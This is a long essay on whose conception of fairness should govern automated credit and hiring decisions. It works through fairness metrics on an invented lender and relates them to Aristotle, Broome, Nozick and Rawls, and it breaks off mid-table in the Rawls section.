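# Whose conception of fairness should govern automated decisions in credit and hiring

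## What a lender or employer decides when it automates a decision

Automated decision-making in credit and hiring is the use of statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan or a job interview. A lender or employer fits a model to records of past borrowers or employees, then uses it to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay the loan or do the job well. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that psychometricians have asked since the 1960s whether educational tests that predict performance at school or work are fair. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers now ask the same about machine learning, under the name algorithmic fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as fairness in the ordinary sense, and people disagree about what that requires. A conception of fairness is a view about which differences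 between people may justify giving them different things, so two people can agree on every figure in a lender's records and still hold different conceptions.

In Finland, a lender refused a customer credit for an online purchase. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the lender's scoring system used gender, age, language and place of residence, and did not assess the customer's own finances. Finland's equality tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* names the lender as Svea Ekonomi and dates the tribunal's decision to 21 March 2018.

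Suppose people with this customer's profile did default more often. Some observers will say that the lender had to base its decision on something and used the evidence it had, while others will object that the customer was refused because of strangers' defaults. The tribunal settled the legal question for this lender, but removing gender and language from the model would not have ended the argument, because people can object to each of the many other choices a lender makes before it refuses credit.

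### From a goal to a refusal

A bank starts making choices before there is any data. It may want to maximise its profit, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that someone who rejects that goal will also reject a model that serves it well, whatever the model's fairness statistics. The bank also decides which outcomes are possible for an applicant. If it can only grant or refuse the loan, no model can lead to a longer loan at lower interest, which some of the refused applicants might have been able to repay.

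Next, the lender or employer has to turn its goal into a measurable outcome for a computer to predict, called the target variable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this is easy for a spam filter, since people roughly agree on which messages are spam. Default on a loan can be defined in more than one way. Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counted people as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account, of any kind, in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, 18% of people default in this sense, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different outcomes, so a lender that switches from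 one to the other changes what it means by a bad risk.

The choice is harder in hiring, because personnel files don't record who is a "good employee". *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) uses the recruitment of police officers as its example. A human manager can look for good workers without defining "good", but the people who build a model must specify an outcome, or a weighted index of several. Arrests made, complaints received and years of service could each produce a different ranking of the same recruits. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which describes a simulator for teaching people about this choice, lists several definitions that real employers could use, including the judgement of various managers, years to promotion, length of tenure and number of sales. In one of its demonstrations, two models with different targets gave American candidates median scores of about 0.57 and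 0.63.

An employer therefore has latitude in choosing a target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) argues that if several targets each have merit as a basis for selection, any combination of them is arguably reasonable too, so an employer can defend a range of models that select different people. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) points out that an employer can pick a target that serves its business but causes an avoidable disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a protected group, which the law may forbid), when another target would have served the business at least as well. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), collecting more data only makes the model better at capturing a flawed target. The same book warns that fairness checks that use the target become meaningless or misleading when the target is discriminatory, and several of the best-known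 checks do use it.

The next step is training, in which a computer finds which features of past applicants correlated with the outcome. The records of past outcomes are incomplete. A lender knows whether an applicant repaid only if someone granted the loan, and in the model of hiring in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), the firm sees performance only for applicants whom a human manager hired in an earlier round. The records can also be skewed. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities whose members historically lent to each other informally, so a measure of past repayment that covers only formal banks will understate how reliably they repay.

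Some decisions about data have little to do with accuracy. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, which reflects a judgement about how long a failure should count against someone. The choice of inputs can raise a similar issue. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses the example of hair length, which correlates strongly with gender in many cultures and is unlikely to contribute to anyone's risk of default. It argues that a lender should choose inputs for their causal connection to repayment, rather than follow the traditional advice to use everything available.

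The trained model gives each applicant a score, here an estimated probability of repaying. A score of 70% is accurate if about seven in ten of the people who receive it repay, even if there is no way to tell from the score which of them will.

To get from scores to decisions the lender needs a cutoff, the value at or above which it accepts an applicant, and the right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets out a simplified bank's calculation. For a loan of size s at interest rate z, to an applicant who repays with probability p, the expected gain is

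p·z·s − (1 − p)·s

which is the interest if the applicant repays, less the whole loan if the applicant defaults. Take a loan of 4 units at 25% interest. Repayment earns the lender 1 unit and default loses it 4, so the loan breaks even where p − 4(1 − p) = 0, at p = 80%. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved a general version in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), working with decisions to detain defendants before trial. A decision maker who cares only about total benefit minus total cost should apply one cutoff to everybody, and the relative size of the benefit and the cost fixes where it lies.

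The bank's formula leaves out what a wrongly refused applicant loses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works through an example with the same kind of bank and sets the cost of a refusal at zero, which is a fair simplification from the bank's side. But one applicant may have wanted the loan for a degree and another for a holiday home, and the standard ways of evaluating a model count those two refusals as equal.

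A default hurts the borrower too. Liu, Dean and colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), ran simulations in which repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. With those figures, a loan improves the borrower's expected score whenever the chance of repaying is above two thirds. If an applicant's chance of repaying is between two thirds and the lender's 80% threshold, the loan would on average help the borrower and lose the lender money. The lender cannot determine from data, however much it has, whether it ought to make that loan.

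Finally, someone acts on the score, and it may not be the firm that calculated it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. heise online's *ECJ* reported that the data the agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, which did not explain the refusal. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

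Most of the interested parties appear in that small dispute: the decision subject (the person the decision is about), the company that wants reliable customers, the vendor that sells it scores, and the public authorities that police them both. Two groups that are easy to overlook also have a stake in the rules. Applicants whom a lender accepts will be harmed by a loan they cannot repay, and the wider public has to live with the rules' effects on who can borrow and who can work.

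### One lender, two thousand applicants

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Its model gives each applicant a score equal to their true chance of repaying, which is the best any model can do. As above, the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Expected gain per loan |
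|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 300 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 300 | 300 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 100 | 400 | −2.0 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay if everyone in it got a loan. It is 79% in A (790 people) and 64% in B (640 people). The lender applies the same cutoff to both groups, at the break-even point of 80%. It accepts the 600 people in A and the 300 in B who have a 90% chance of repaying, refuses everyone else, and expects to earn 900 × 0.5 = 450 units.

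A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats groups or individuals. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the lender accepts the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant repays or would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender accepts an applicant, given that the applicant belongs to group A.

- *Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, holds when the lender accepts every group at the same rate: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). This lender accepts 60% of A and 30% of B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, and parity would be 1.
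- *Conditional statistical parity* asks for equal acceptance rates only among people who are alike in features L that someone has judged legitimate: P(D = 1 | L, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L, G = B). If the chance of repaying is the legitimate feature, the lender passes, because it accepts everyone at 90% and nobody below, in both groups.
- *Equal opportunity* looks only at those who would repay: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Hardt and colleagues gave the metric its name, which invites confusion with equality of opportunity, the much older moral principle that people should compete for positions on fair terms. In A the lender accepts 540 of 790 would-be repayers, or 68.4%. In B it accepts 270 of 640, or 42.2%.
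- *Equalized odds* adds a second condition, that would-be defaulters also have the same chance of acceptance in each group. The lender accepts 60 of the 210 in A (28.6%) and 30 of the 360 in B (8.3%).
- *Predictive parity* turns the question round and asks how accepted applicants perform: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). Here the lender passes exactly, with 90% repaying in both groups.
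- *Calibration* requires that a given score go with the same repayment rate in each group. The lender passes by construction. Some writers use the name predictive parity for this metric as well.

Better engineering would not make these verdicts agree, since Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that predictive parity rules out equal error rates when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Some of the verdicts also depend on the cutoff. If a default cost this lender 2 units instead of 4, break-even would fall to 67%, the people at 70% would get loans too, and the ratio of acceptance rates would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 without a change in anyone's score. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) criticizes credit scoring in general on this point, because the cutoff may reflect a lender's appetite for risk, its product design or market conditions,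 so a model can look more or less fair for reasons outside the model.

Conditional statistical parity also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which factors can legitimately justify treating applicants differently. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men than with women about repayment deadlines. Women would then be lower credit risks than men with the same credit history, so a bank that treated equal histories equally would be unfair to the women.

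Two further metrics start from the individual. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires a lender to treat similar people similarly. The difference between two people's chances of acceptance may not exceed the distance between them on some agreed measure of similarity. Whether a lender meets this requirement depends on the measure. If distance is the gap in the chance of repaying, applicants at 90% and 70% are 0.2 apart. A sharp cutoff between them fails the test, because one applicant is certain of a loan and the other is certain of a refusal. The same cutoff would pass under a measure that put the two applicants at the maximum distance of 1. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the measure, and acknowledged that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their proposal.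 *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, attributes the difficulty to the goal, because whether two applicants count as similar depends on what the decision is for.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced *counterfactual fairness* in a 2017 paper of that name. It holds when a person's result would be the same had only a protected feature, such as gender, been different. Whatever gender has caused must change along with the entry in the gender field, so if discrimination has held down a woman's salary, the comparison uses the salary she would have had as a man. The table above cannot show whether the invented lender passes, because that depends on why B has half as many people at 90% as A does.

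Unlike a lender, an employer usually has a fixed number of positions to fill, so accepting one applicant means refusing another, and the effective cutoff rises and falls with the competition. The employer also decides for itself what counts as success and observes it only in the people it hired, whereas a credit bureau may have records of how a refused borrower handled other debts.

The invented lender can truthfully tell a regulator that it held everyone to one standard and that its borrowers in both groups repay equally often. An advocate for group B can reply, also truthfully, that a reliable person in B has a much worse chance of getting a loan than a reliable person in A. The lender refused 370 people in B who would have repaid, and 250 in A. The two sides can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the lender was unfair to the 370, to all 620, to group B as a whole,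 or to nobody.

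## Aristotle and the claim of merit

The invented lender refused 370 people in group B who would have repaid. They might say that they deserved a loan, and the lender might answer that it lent to the applicants who deserved it most. Both are appealing to merit, and the classic analysis of that appeal is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. He observed that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones.

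### Shares in proportion

On Aristotle's account, a distribution involves at least four terms: two people and the two things they receive. It is just when the ratio between the things equals the ratio between the people.

share of i / share of j = merit of i / merit of j

Suppose a lender has 130 units of credit to split between two applicants, one with a 90% chance of repaying and one with a 40% chance. If merit is the chance of repaying, the first applicant gets 90 units and the second gets 40. If merit is the standing of a free citizen, which both applicants have, each gets 65. If merit is wealth and the second applicant is three times as rich, the first gets 32.5 and the second gets 97.5. All three divisions satisfy the formula. Researchers have asked members of the public to judge splits of this kind.

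Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees distribution should follow merit in some sense, but that democrats identify merit with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Most modern arguments about automated decisions have the same form. A lender and its critic can both accept that credit should follow merit but disagree about what counts as merit.

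The formula also requires merit to be quantifiable. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) note in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that a principle of desert requires a numerical measure of deservingness that allows comparisons between people. Even a good measure may not determine the ratio between two people's merit. If two applicants have 90% and 70% chances of repaying, the ratio is nine to seven, but their chances of default are 10% and 30%, so one could equally call the first applicant three times as safe.

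### Treating like cases alike

The formula gives equal shares to people of equal merit, which is the familiar maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this maxim supports both sides of the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The same problem arises with the invented lender. It treated all applicants with the same score alike, but it accepted 68% of would-be repayers in A and 42% in B, so whether it followed the maxim depends on whether "like cases" means people with the same score or people who would repay.

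The legal scholar Peter Westen made a general objection to Aristotle's maxim of treating like cases alike in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). No two people are alike in every respect, so applying the maxim requires a rule about which respects matter. Anyone who has such a rule can apply it directly, without the maxim.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, model the decision that each person deserves and require it to be independent of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, among people with the same relevant characteristics. They acknowledge that a coin flip would also meet this requirement. So would a model that refused everyone in one postcode, if postcode were counted as a relevant characteristic. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that almost any trained model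 is consistent in a minimal sense, because it gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

I would be too quick to conclude that the maxim is useless.

 

A lender that publicly commits to one standard for which applicants count as alike has to apply it even to those it would rather favour or avoid, which rules out some abuses. But the maxim of treating like cases alike is incomplete as an account of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of airport screening, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers pose different risks, and many people think that uniformity is what makes the screening fair.

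### What the scores measure

In *Politics*, Aristotle offers a way to decide which differences between people are relevant. Among flute players of equal skill, the better born have no claim to better flutes, because they will not play any better. The best flutes should go to the best player, even if that player is far inferior in birth and beauty, and even if these are greater goods than flute-playing. If any superiority counted, he argues, a person's height could justify a larger share of political rights. What counts as merit therefore depends on what people do with the thing they receive.

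The argument works well against a lender that uses hair length, but less well against one that uses wealth, because Aristotle allows that birth and wealth would matter if they contributed to excellence in flute-playing. They do not, but wealth does contribute to repaying a loan. A borrower with savings can pay the next instalment after losing a job, while an equally conscientious borrower without savings may not be able to.

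A credit score therefore combines things that people might call merit with others that few would. It partly measures reliability, since some people take more care than others to pay on time, but it also measures wealth and luck. An account that is 90 days overdue looks the same in the records whether the borrower was careless or in hospital. Zhang and colleagues define the deserved decision as the one that accords with a person's actions, efforts or abilities, and measure unfairness as the probability that the actual decision differs from it. Yet their example of a deserved loan depends on annual income, the ratio of debt to income and the number of past overdue payments. Under this rule, a scrupulous applicant whom a bank refuses for low income has received the deserved decision. The refusal may be sound lending, but the claim that the applicant deserved it needs a separate argument.

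Hiring looks closer to Aristotle's example of the flutes, at least when an employer tests applicants on the work itself. But many hiring scores predict promotion, length of tenure or sales. Promotion depends partly on what managers thought of past employees, tenure on whether people could afford to stay, and sales on which customers the firm assigned them. A model trained on promotions may therefore favor applicants who resemble the employees past managers liked.

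People can also disagree about what a loan is for. A bank may see it as a way to earn interest, which makes repayment the relevant excellence. Someone else may say that credit exists so that people without savings can study or buy a home, in which case wealth weakens an applicant's claim.

### Can anyone deserve a loan in advance?

Modern philosophers call the fact that makes a person deserve something a desert base. According to Kuppler and colleagues, it should be morally relevant, so that we can judge it good or bad, and many theorists add that the person must be responsible for it. When people produce something together, the usual candidates are contribution, effort, and the burdens or sacrifices a person has borne. These can conflict. If one salesperson closes ten deals with ease and another works twice the hours to close six, the first deserves more on the basis of contribution and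 the second on the basis of effort.

The main argument for rewarding desert is that it treats people as responsible for what they do. One objection is that contributions depend on talent, and talent is largely luck. Another is that citizens disagree about what makes someone deserving, so a state that enforces one view may be objectionably paternalistic. Kuppler and colleagues add that desert may not require responsibility, since a customer who unknowingly buys a broken product deserves compensation without having done anything to earn it.

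Contribution, effort and sacrifice all lie in the past, whereas a credit or hiring score predicts what an applicant will do. Of every ten applicants whom the invented lender refuses at a 70% chance of repaying, about seven would have repaid. If people deserve loans because of what they will do, those seven deserved one, but their scores don't distinguish them from the other three. It is also odd to say that the other three deserve refusal for defaults they have not committed and never will if the lender refuses them.

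A defender of merit can answer that the score is evidence of a trait the applicant already has. Reliability may exist before the loan, just as a flute player's skill exists before the concert. This is plausible when a model relies on someone's record of paying bills. It is much less plausible for the Finnish customer's language and place of residence, which might predict default without showing anything about character or conduct.

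Some philosophers hold that a person can come to deserve an opportunity after receiving it, by making good use of it. This fits how people talk about a young employee who justified a risky appointment. But it gives a lender no basis for a cutoff, because no applicant has earned or forfeited the loan when the lender decides, and those the lender refuses never get the chance to earn it.

It may be better to separate merit from desert. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, treat merit as one possible ground for a claim, alongside desert and need. The best candidate has no claim to work at a company without vacancies, but once there is a vacancy, their fit for the role may give them a stronger claim than other candidates. A prediction can be evidence of fit without being evidence that the candidate has earned anything.

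### The rule and the exception

Any model will sometimes be wrong about a person for reasons that its inputs do not capture. Aristotle discussed the same difficulty in written law. Laws have to be written in general terms, he argued, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case, so the legislator provides for the usual case and accepts some error. Equity means correcting that error by deciding the unusual case as the legislator would have if present. He compared equity to the flexible lead rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

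A cutoff applies rigidly, even to an applicant whose only missed payments fell during three months in hospital. A loan officer with discretion might conclude that the bank adopted its rule on missed payments to identify careless borrowers, and make an exception. Binns discusses a related ideal, individualised justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed case by case. Even a model that satisfies individual fairness can violate this ideal, because it still generalises across everyone who shares the same recorded features. Adding more features makes these groups smaller, but the lender still judges each applicant by what other people did.

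Discretion also has drawbacks. It allows an officer to make an exception for a friend as well as for the hospital patient. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. They also warn that social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

### When the good cannot be divided

Proportion is easy to apply to 130 units of credit but much harder to apply to a job, because an employer cannot give one candidate nine sixteenths of a post and another seven sixteenths. If the stronger candidate gets the whole post, the weaker one gets nothing, however small the difference between them.

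The philosopher John Broome proposed an answer in a 1990 paper, *Fairness*. Some reasons for giving a person a good are also duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. Fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", and when the good is indivisible, a weighted lottery can partly achieve this by giving stronger claims a greater chance. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that Broome regards even the lottery as second best. Two people with equal claims would be treated perfectly fairly if neither got the good. But fairness is only one value among several, and the benefit of giving the good to somebody usually outweighs the unfairness.

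Broome argues for weighting by considering nearly equal claims. If two people with equal claims should each have a 50% chance, it is hard to believe that a minute difference between their claims should reduce one person's chance to zero. Brad Hooker objects with a case of very unequal claims, in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance seems wrong, and giving the medicine to the first seems completely fair. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery in this case. The weaker claim might win, which would be seriously unfair, and when claims are very unequal that risk outweighs the procedural fairness of giving everyone a chance.

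A lottery also discards information that the decision maker has paid to collect. To see how much that might cost, suppose the invented lender still makes 900 loans to its 2,000 applicants, but gives each applicant a chance of a loan proportional to their probability of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Chance of a loan with the cutoff | Chance of a loan in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
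| 90% | 900 | 100% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 600 | 0% | 44.1% |
| 40% | 500 | 0% | 25.2% |

Acceptance rates would move closer together, at 49.7% in A and 40.3% in B. But the expected gain of 450 units would become a loss of about 129, and expected defaults would rise from 90 to about 206. Many of those defaults would hurt the borrowers. A full lottery is therefore a poor way to lend. Broome's argument is also weaker here, because a bank that uses a cutoff does not necessarily have a fixed number of loans to ration.

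Jain and colleagues argue for randomising when the good is really scarce, and much of their argument concerns partial lotteries. An employer with 40 interview slots might give 20 to the top-ranked candidates and allocate the other 20 by weighted lottery among the next 40. In their simulations, such lotteries reduced the expected share of successful selections by less than five percentage points. They also tested the idea on 2003 Swiss data, where the task was to give scarce job-search support to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter of predictions was right only about 63% of the time, and a partial lottery around the boundary lowered that figure by just 0.8%.

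Another of their methods randomises where the model's predictions are uncertain. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave support to everyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter, and held a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by how many models had selected each person. When the models were random forests, the lottery allocated 32% of the places and reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. These results largely answer the complaint about wasted information for cases near the boundary, because the ranking there contained little information. Jain and colleagues do not extend the argument to criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately and defendants do not compete with one another for verdicts.

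*Smooth Partial Lotteries* offers a simpler rule.

 

Under the rule in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a candidate's chance of selection rises in a straight line with estimated quality, from zero for the weakest to certainty for the strongest. A small change in one reviewer's opinion therefore has only a limited effect on anyone's chance. The rule avoids the sharp cutoff that fails Dwork and colleagues' test of individual fairness. It also meets Hooker's objection, because a candidate with a very weak claim can have no chance at all.

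Jain and colleagues have another reason for randomising. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue, so one model's mistake could shut the same person out of many firms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. With three candidates and two firms that each hire one person, one candidate must miss out. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate's chance of missing out is one third whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 cases) or rank separately (12 of 36).

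The two papers partly count different things. One person can receive several interviews, so randomising interviews can spread them across more people, whereas in Hedden and Raghavan's model each person takes one job. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an extra interview helps someone much if they never get an offer. Randomisation is therefore easier to defend as a way to respect close claims than as a way to reduce the number of people without work.

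### Whose money is it?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a lender distributes something to which applicants have claims. Aristotle applied his proportion to honours, money and other goods that members of a political community divide among themselves, but he classed loans as voluntary transactions. In transactions, justice means correcting a wrong. If two people hold 50 units each and one cheats the other out of 20, a judge takes the 20 back and returns it to the victim. The remedy is the same whether a good person cheated a bad one or the reverse, so it does not depend on the victim's merit, or credit score.

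In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the modern argument against treating private wealth as a common stock. On his entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when no one owned it, or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution that came about in this way is just, whatever its pattern. Nozick rejected principles that require holdings to match merit, need or any similar measure, because people's free choices will keep upsetting the match and only continual interference could restore it.

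On this view, if the hypothetical lender acquired its capital justly, it may lend to whomever it likes. A refusal takes nothing the applicant already owned, and the lender need not justify its cutoff to anyone. Most people reason this way about someone who lends money to a cousin but not to a neighbour. But the view would also permit a bank to refuse every woman who applied.

The standard reply is that the holdings may not have been justly acquired. Nozick included a principle of rectification for holdings that came from force, theft or fraud. Suppose an earlier government seized land from the grandparents of people in B and sold it cheaply to the grandparents of people in A. Part of the gap between the groups' base rates might come from that seizure, and so might part of the money now on deposit with the lender. Nozick's theory would not protect those holdings, and a uniform cutoff would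 pass some effects of the old wrong on to a new generation.

Deciding what the lender should do about it is much harder. Aristotle's judge had a known wrongdoer, a known victim and a sum to return, but this lender may have seized nothing, and no one can calculate what each applicant in B would otherwise have owned. Nozick acknowledged the difficulty and suggested a rough rule: society might be arranged to make its worst-off group as well off as possible, on the assumption that victims of past injustice are likely to be in that group. He also accepted that past injustices might be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time.

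The reply from past injustice is also limited in scope. If private bankers had refused to lend to B's grandparents out of prejudice, but without force or fraud, there would be nothing to rectify under Nozick's principles, because the bankers were free to refuse. Anyone who thinks those refusals were unjust has to reject Nozick's starting point and argue that the distribution of access to credit needs a justification, even when the money is private.

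## Rawls, luck and equality of opportunity

The best-known argument that access to credit and jobs needs a justification comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If the invented lender and its 2,000 applicants negotiated rules for credit, each would push for the rules that suited them, and the result would depend on who could hold out longest. Rawls asked what people would agree to if they could not bargain for their own advantage.

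### Choosing rules from behind a veil

In Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, people choose the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, sex, race, talents or aims in life. Someone who could be either a banker or a loan applicant has no reason to choose rules that favor bankers. Smuha (2025) explains in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* that fairness here describes the conditions of the agreement, and justice describes what people agree to. Researchers have since run experiments that simulate the veil, but Rawls's claim was about what it would be rational to choose.

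He argued that people would choose the following, in order of priority:

1. Everyone has the same full set of basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote.
2. Positions that carry greater rewards are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.
3. Any remaining social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls called this the difference principle.

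Rawls counted the last two as parts of a single principle. Because the principles are ranked, a society may not take the vote away from poor people in exchange for higher incomes, or reserve good jobs for one class to make everyone richer. But it may pay some people more than others. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of doctors, whose high pay is acceptable if it draws enough people into medicine and everyone benefits from having more doctors.

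The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil but rejected the difference principle. Suppose one society gives its three equally large classes incomes of 10, 50 and 90, and another gives them 25, 40 and 55. Harsanyi thought a rational person behind the veil would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the society with the higher average welfare. If income measures welfare, that is the first society, which averages 50 compared with 40 in the second. Rawls would choose the second society, because its poorest class has 25 instead of 10. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) notes that the dispute depends on technical assumptions, such as how willing people are to take risks and whether they should treat every position as equally likely.

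Rawls argued for caution because people behind the veil of ignorance have no basis for assigning probabilities, and because a single choice fixes their prospects for life, with some outcomes that nobody could accept. These reasons are much weaker for a loan. A person who imagines being one of the lender's 2,000 applicants knows the probabilities, and one refusal seldom ruins a life. The veil therefore supports applying the difference principle to a whole society better than it supports using it to set a lender's cutoff.

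### Open competitions and unequal childhoods

Rawls distinguished fair equality of opportunity from a weaker ideal, formal equality of opportunity, also known as "careers open to talents". The formal ideal requires employers to consider anyone who applies and to judge applicants only on abilities relevant to the job. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) equate formal equality in automated decisions with removing sensitive features, such as gender, from the data.

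Fair equality of opportunity also covers how people came to have their abilities. It requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) summarises the idea as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects".

Suppose 100 people from professional families and 100 from working-class families grow up near an engineering firm. In each group, 40 have a talent for the work and want to do it. Private tuition and unpaid internships help 30 of the 40 from professional families become competent engineers, but only 10 of the 40 from working-class families manage it. The firm sets all 200 a realistic test, with names and addresses removed, and hires the 40 who pass.

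Formal equality of opportunity holds, because everyone who could do the job got one. Fair equality of opportunity fails, because a talented and willing person had a 75% chance of a job if they came from a professional family and a 25% chance if they did not. The metric called equal opportunity doesn't reveal this gap, because it is calculated only from people who would do the job well, and the firm hired all of them in both groups. Demographic parity does reveal the gap, since the firm hired 30% of one group and 10% of the other.

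The firm cannot solve the problem by changing its test, because the 30 talented people from working-class families who failed it would do the job badly today. If the firm enforced demographic parity in filling its 40 posts, it would turn away 10 competent engineers and hire 10 people who had never had the training. Better schools or a paid apprenticeship at the firm would help.

In 1962 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which warriors have all the wealth and esteem. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) retells the story with an algorithm that picks the warriors from the results of a contest at age sixteen. The contest is open to everyone, but warriors' children are better fed and better trained, so they tend to win and then have the means to train their own children. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that race can make this cycle more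 systematic, because people usually assign children to their parents' racial group, and the children inherit the effects of past deprivation along with the category.

### One firm and the basic structure

The main objection to judging a lender's model by Rawls's principles is that he wrote them for what he called the basic structure of society, not for lenders. Schultz's *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* (2026) lists the constitution, the courts, property law, the economic system and the family as parts of that structure. Rawls held that firms, churches and universities have to obey the laws of a just society but need not run their own affairs by the difference principle. A restaurant, for example, does not have to hire the worst-off cook. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers who rely on Rawls are using principles for institutions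 where they need principles for individual actions.

One reply is that the markets for credit and jobs belong to the basic structure. Smuha argues that AI systems now help shape that structure, because they affect which opportunities people have. The reply is convincing for a market as a whole, since people's prospects depend heavily on whether they can work and borrow. A legislature can reasonably ask whether the credit market serves the worst off, and respond with a public bank or a subsidy. But the reply does not show that each lender must apply the difference principle. A lender with 1% of the market has little effect on anyone's life prospects, and if it alone lends at a loss, it may go out of business.

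Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that a just society is impossible if only governments follow Rawls's principles, so companies must share the concern for the worst off. He accepts practical limits and does not expect a company to repair the school system. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) agrees that Rawls's ideas apply beyond the institutions he had in mind, but notes that Buijsman chose Rawls because he is influential and did not argue that Rawls's theory suits this setting. Buijsman's argument also has a gap, because the worst off might do better if firms pursued profit under fair rules and the state taxed them to pay for schools and benefits. If so, concern for the worst off would give firms a reason to support those rules and pay those taxes, but not to build the difference principle into every model.

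The case for applying Rawls to a model is strongest when many firms buy it from one vendor. If most employers in a trade screen candidates with the same product, its cutoff works much like a licensing rule, and people who fall below it may be unable to practise the trade anywhere. But the duty then falls mainly on the vendor and its regulators, and only if the product produces the same decisions across firms, which it may not, because employers can set different tests and cutoffs.

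Even firms that want to follow the difference principle face an arithmetic problem. Suppose a lender and an employer each choose between two models that affect two people, Ana and Ben, as follows.

| Model | Benefit to Ana | Benefit to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's unequal model | 3 | 8 |
| Lender's equal model | 4 | 4 |
| Employer's unequal model | 9 | 3 |
| Employer's equal model | 4 | 4 |

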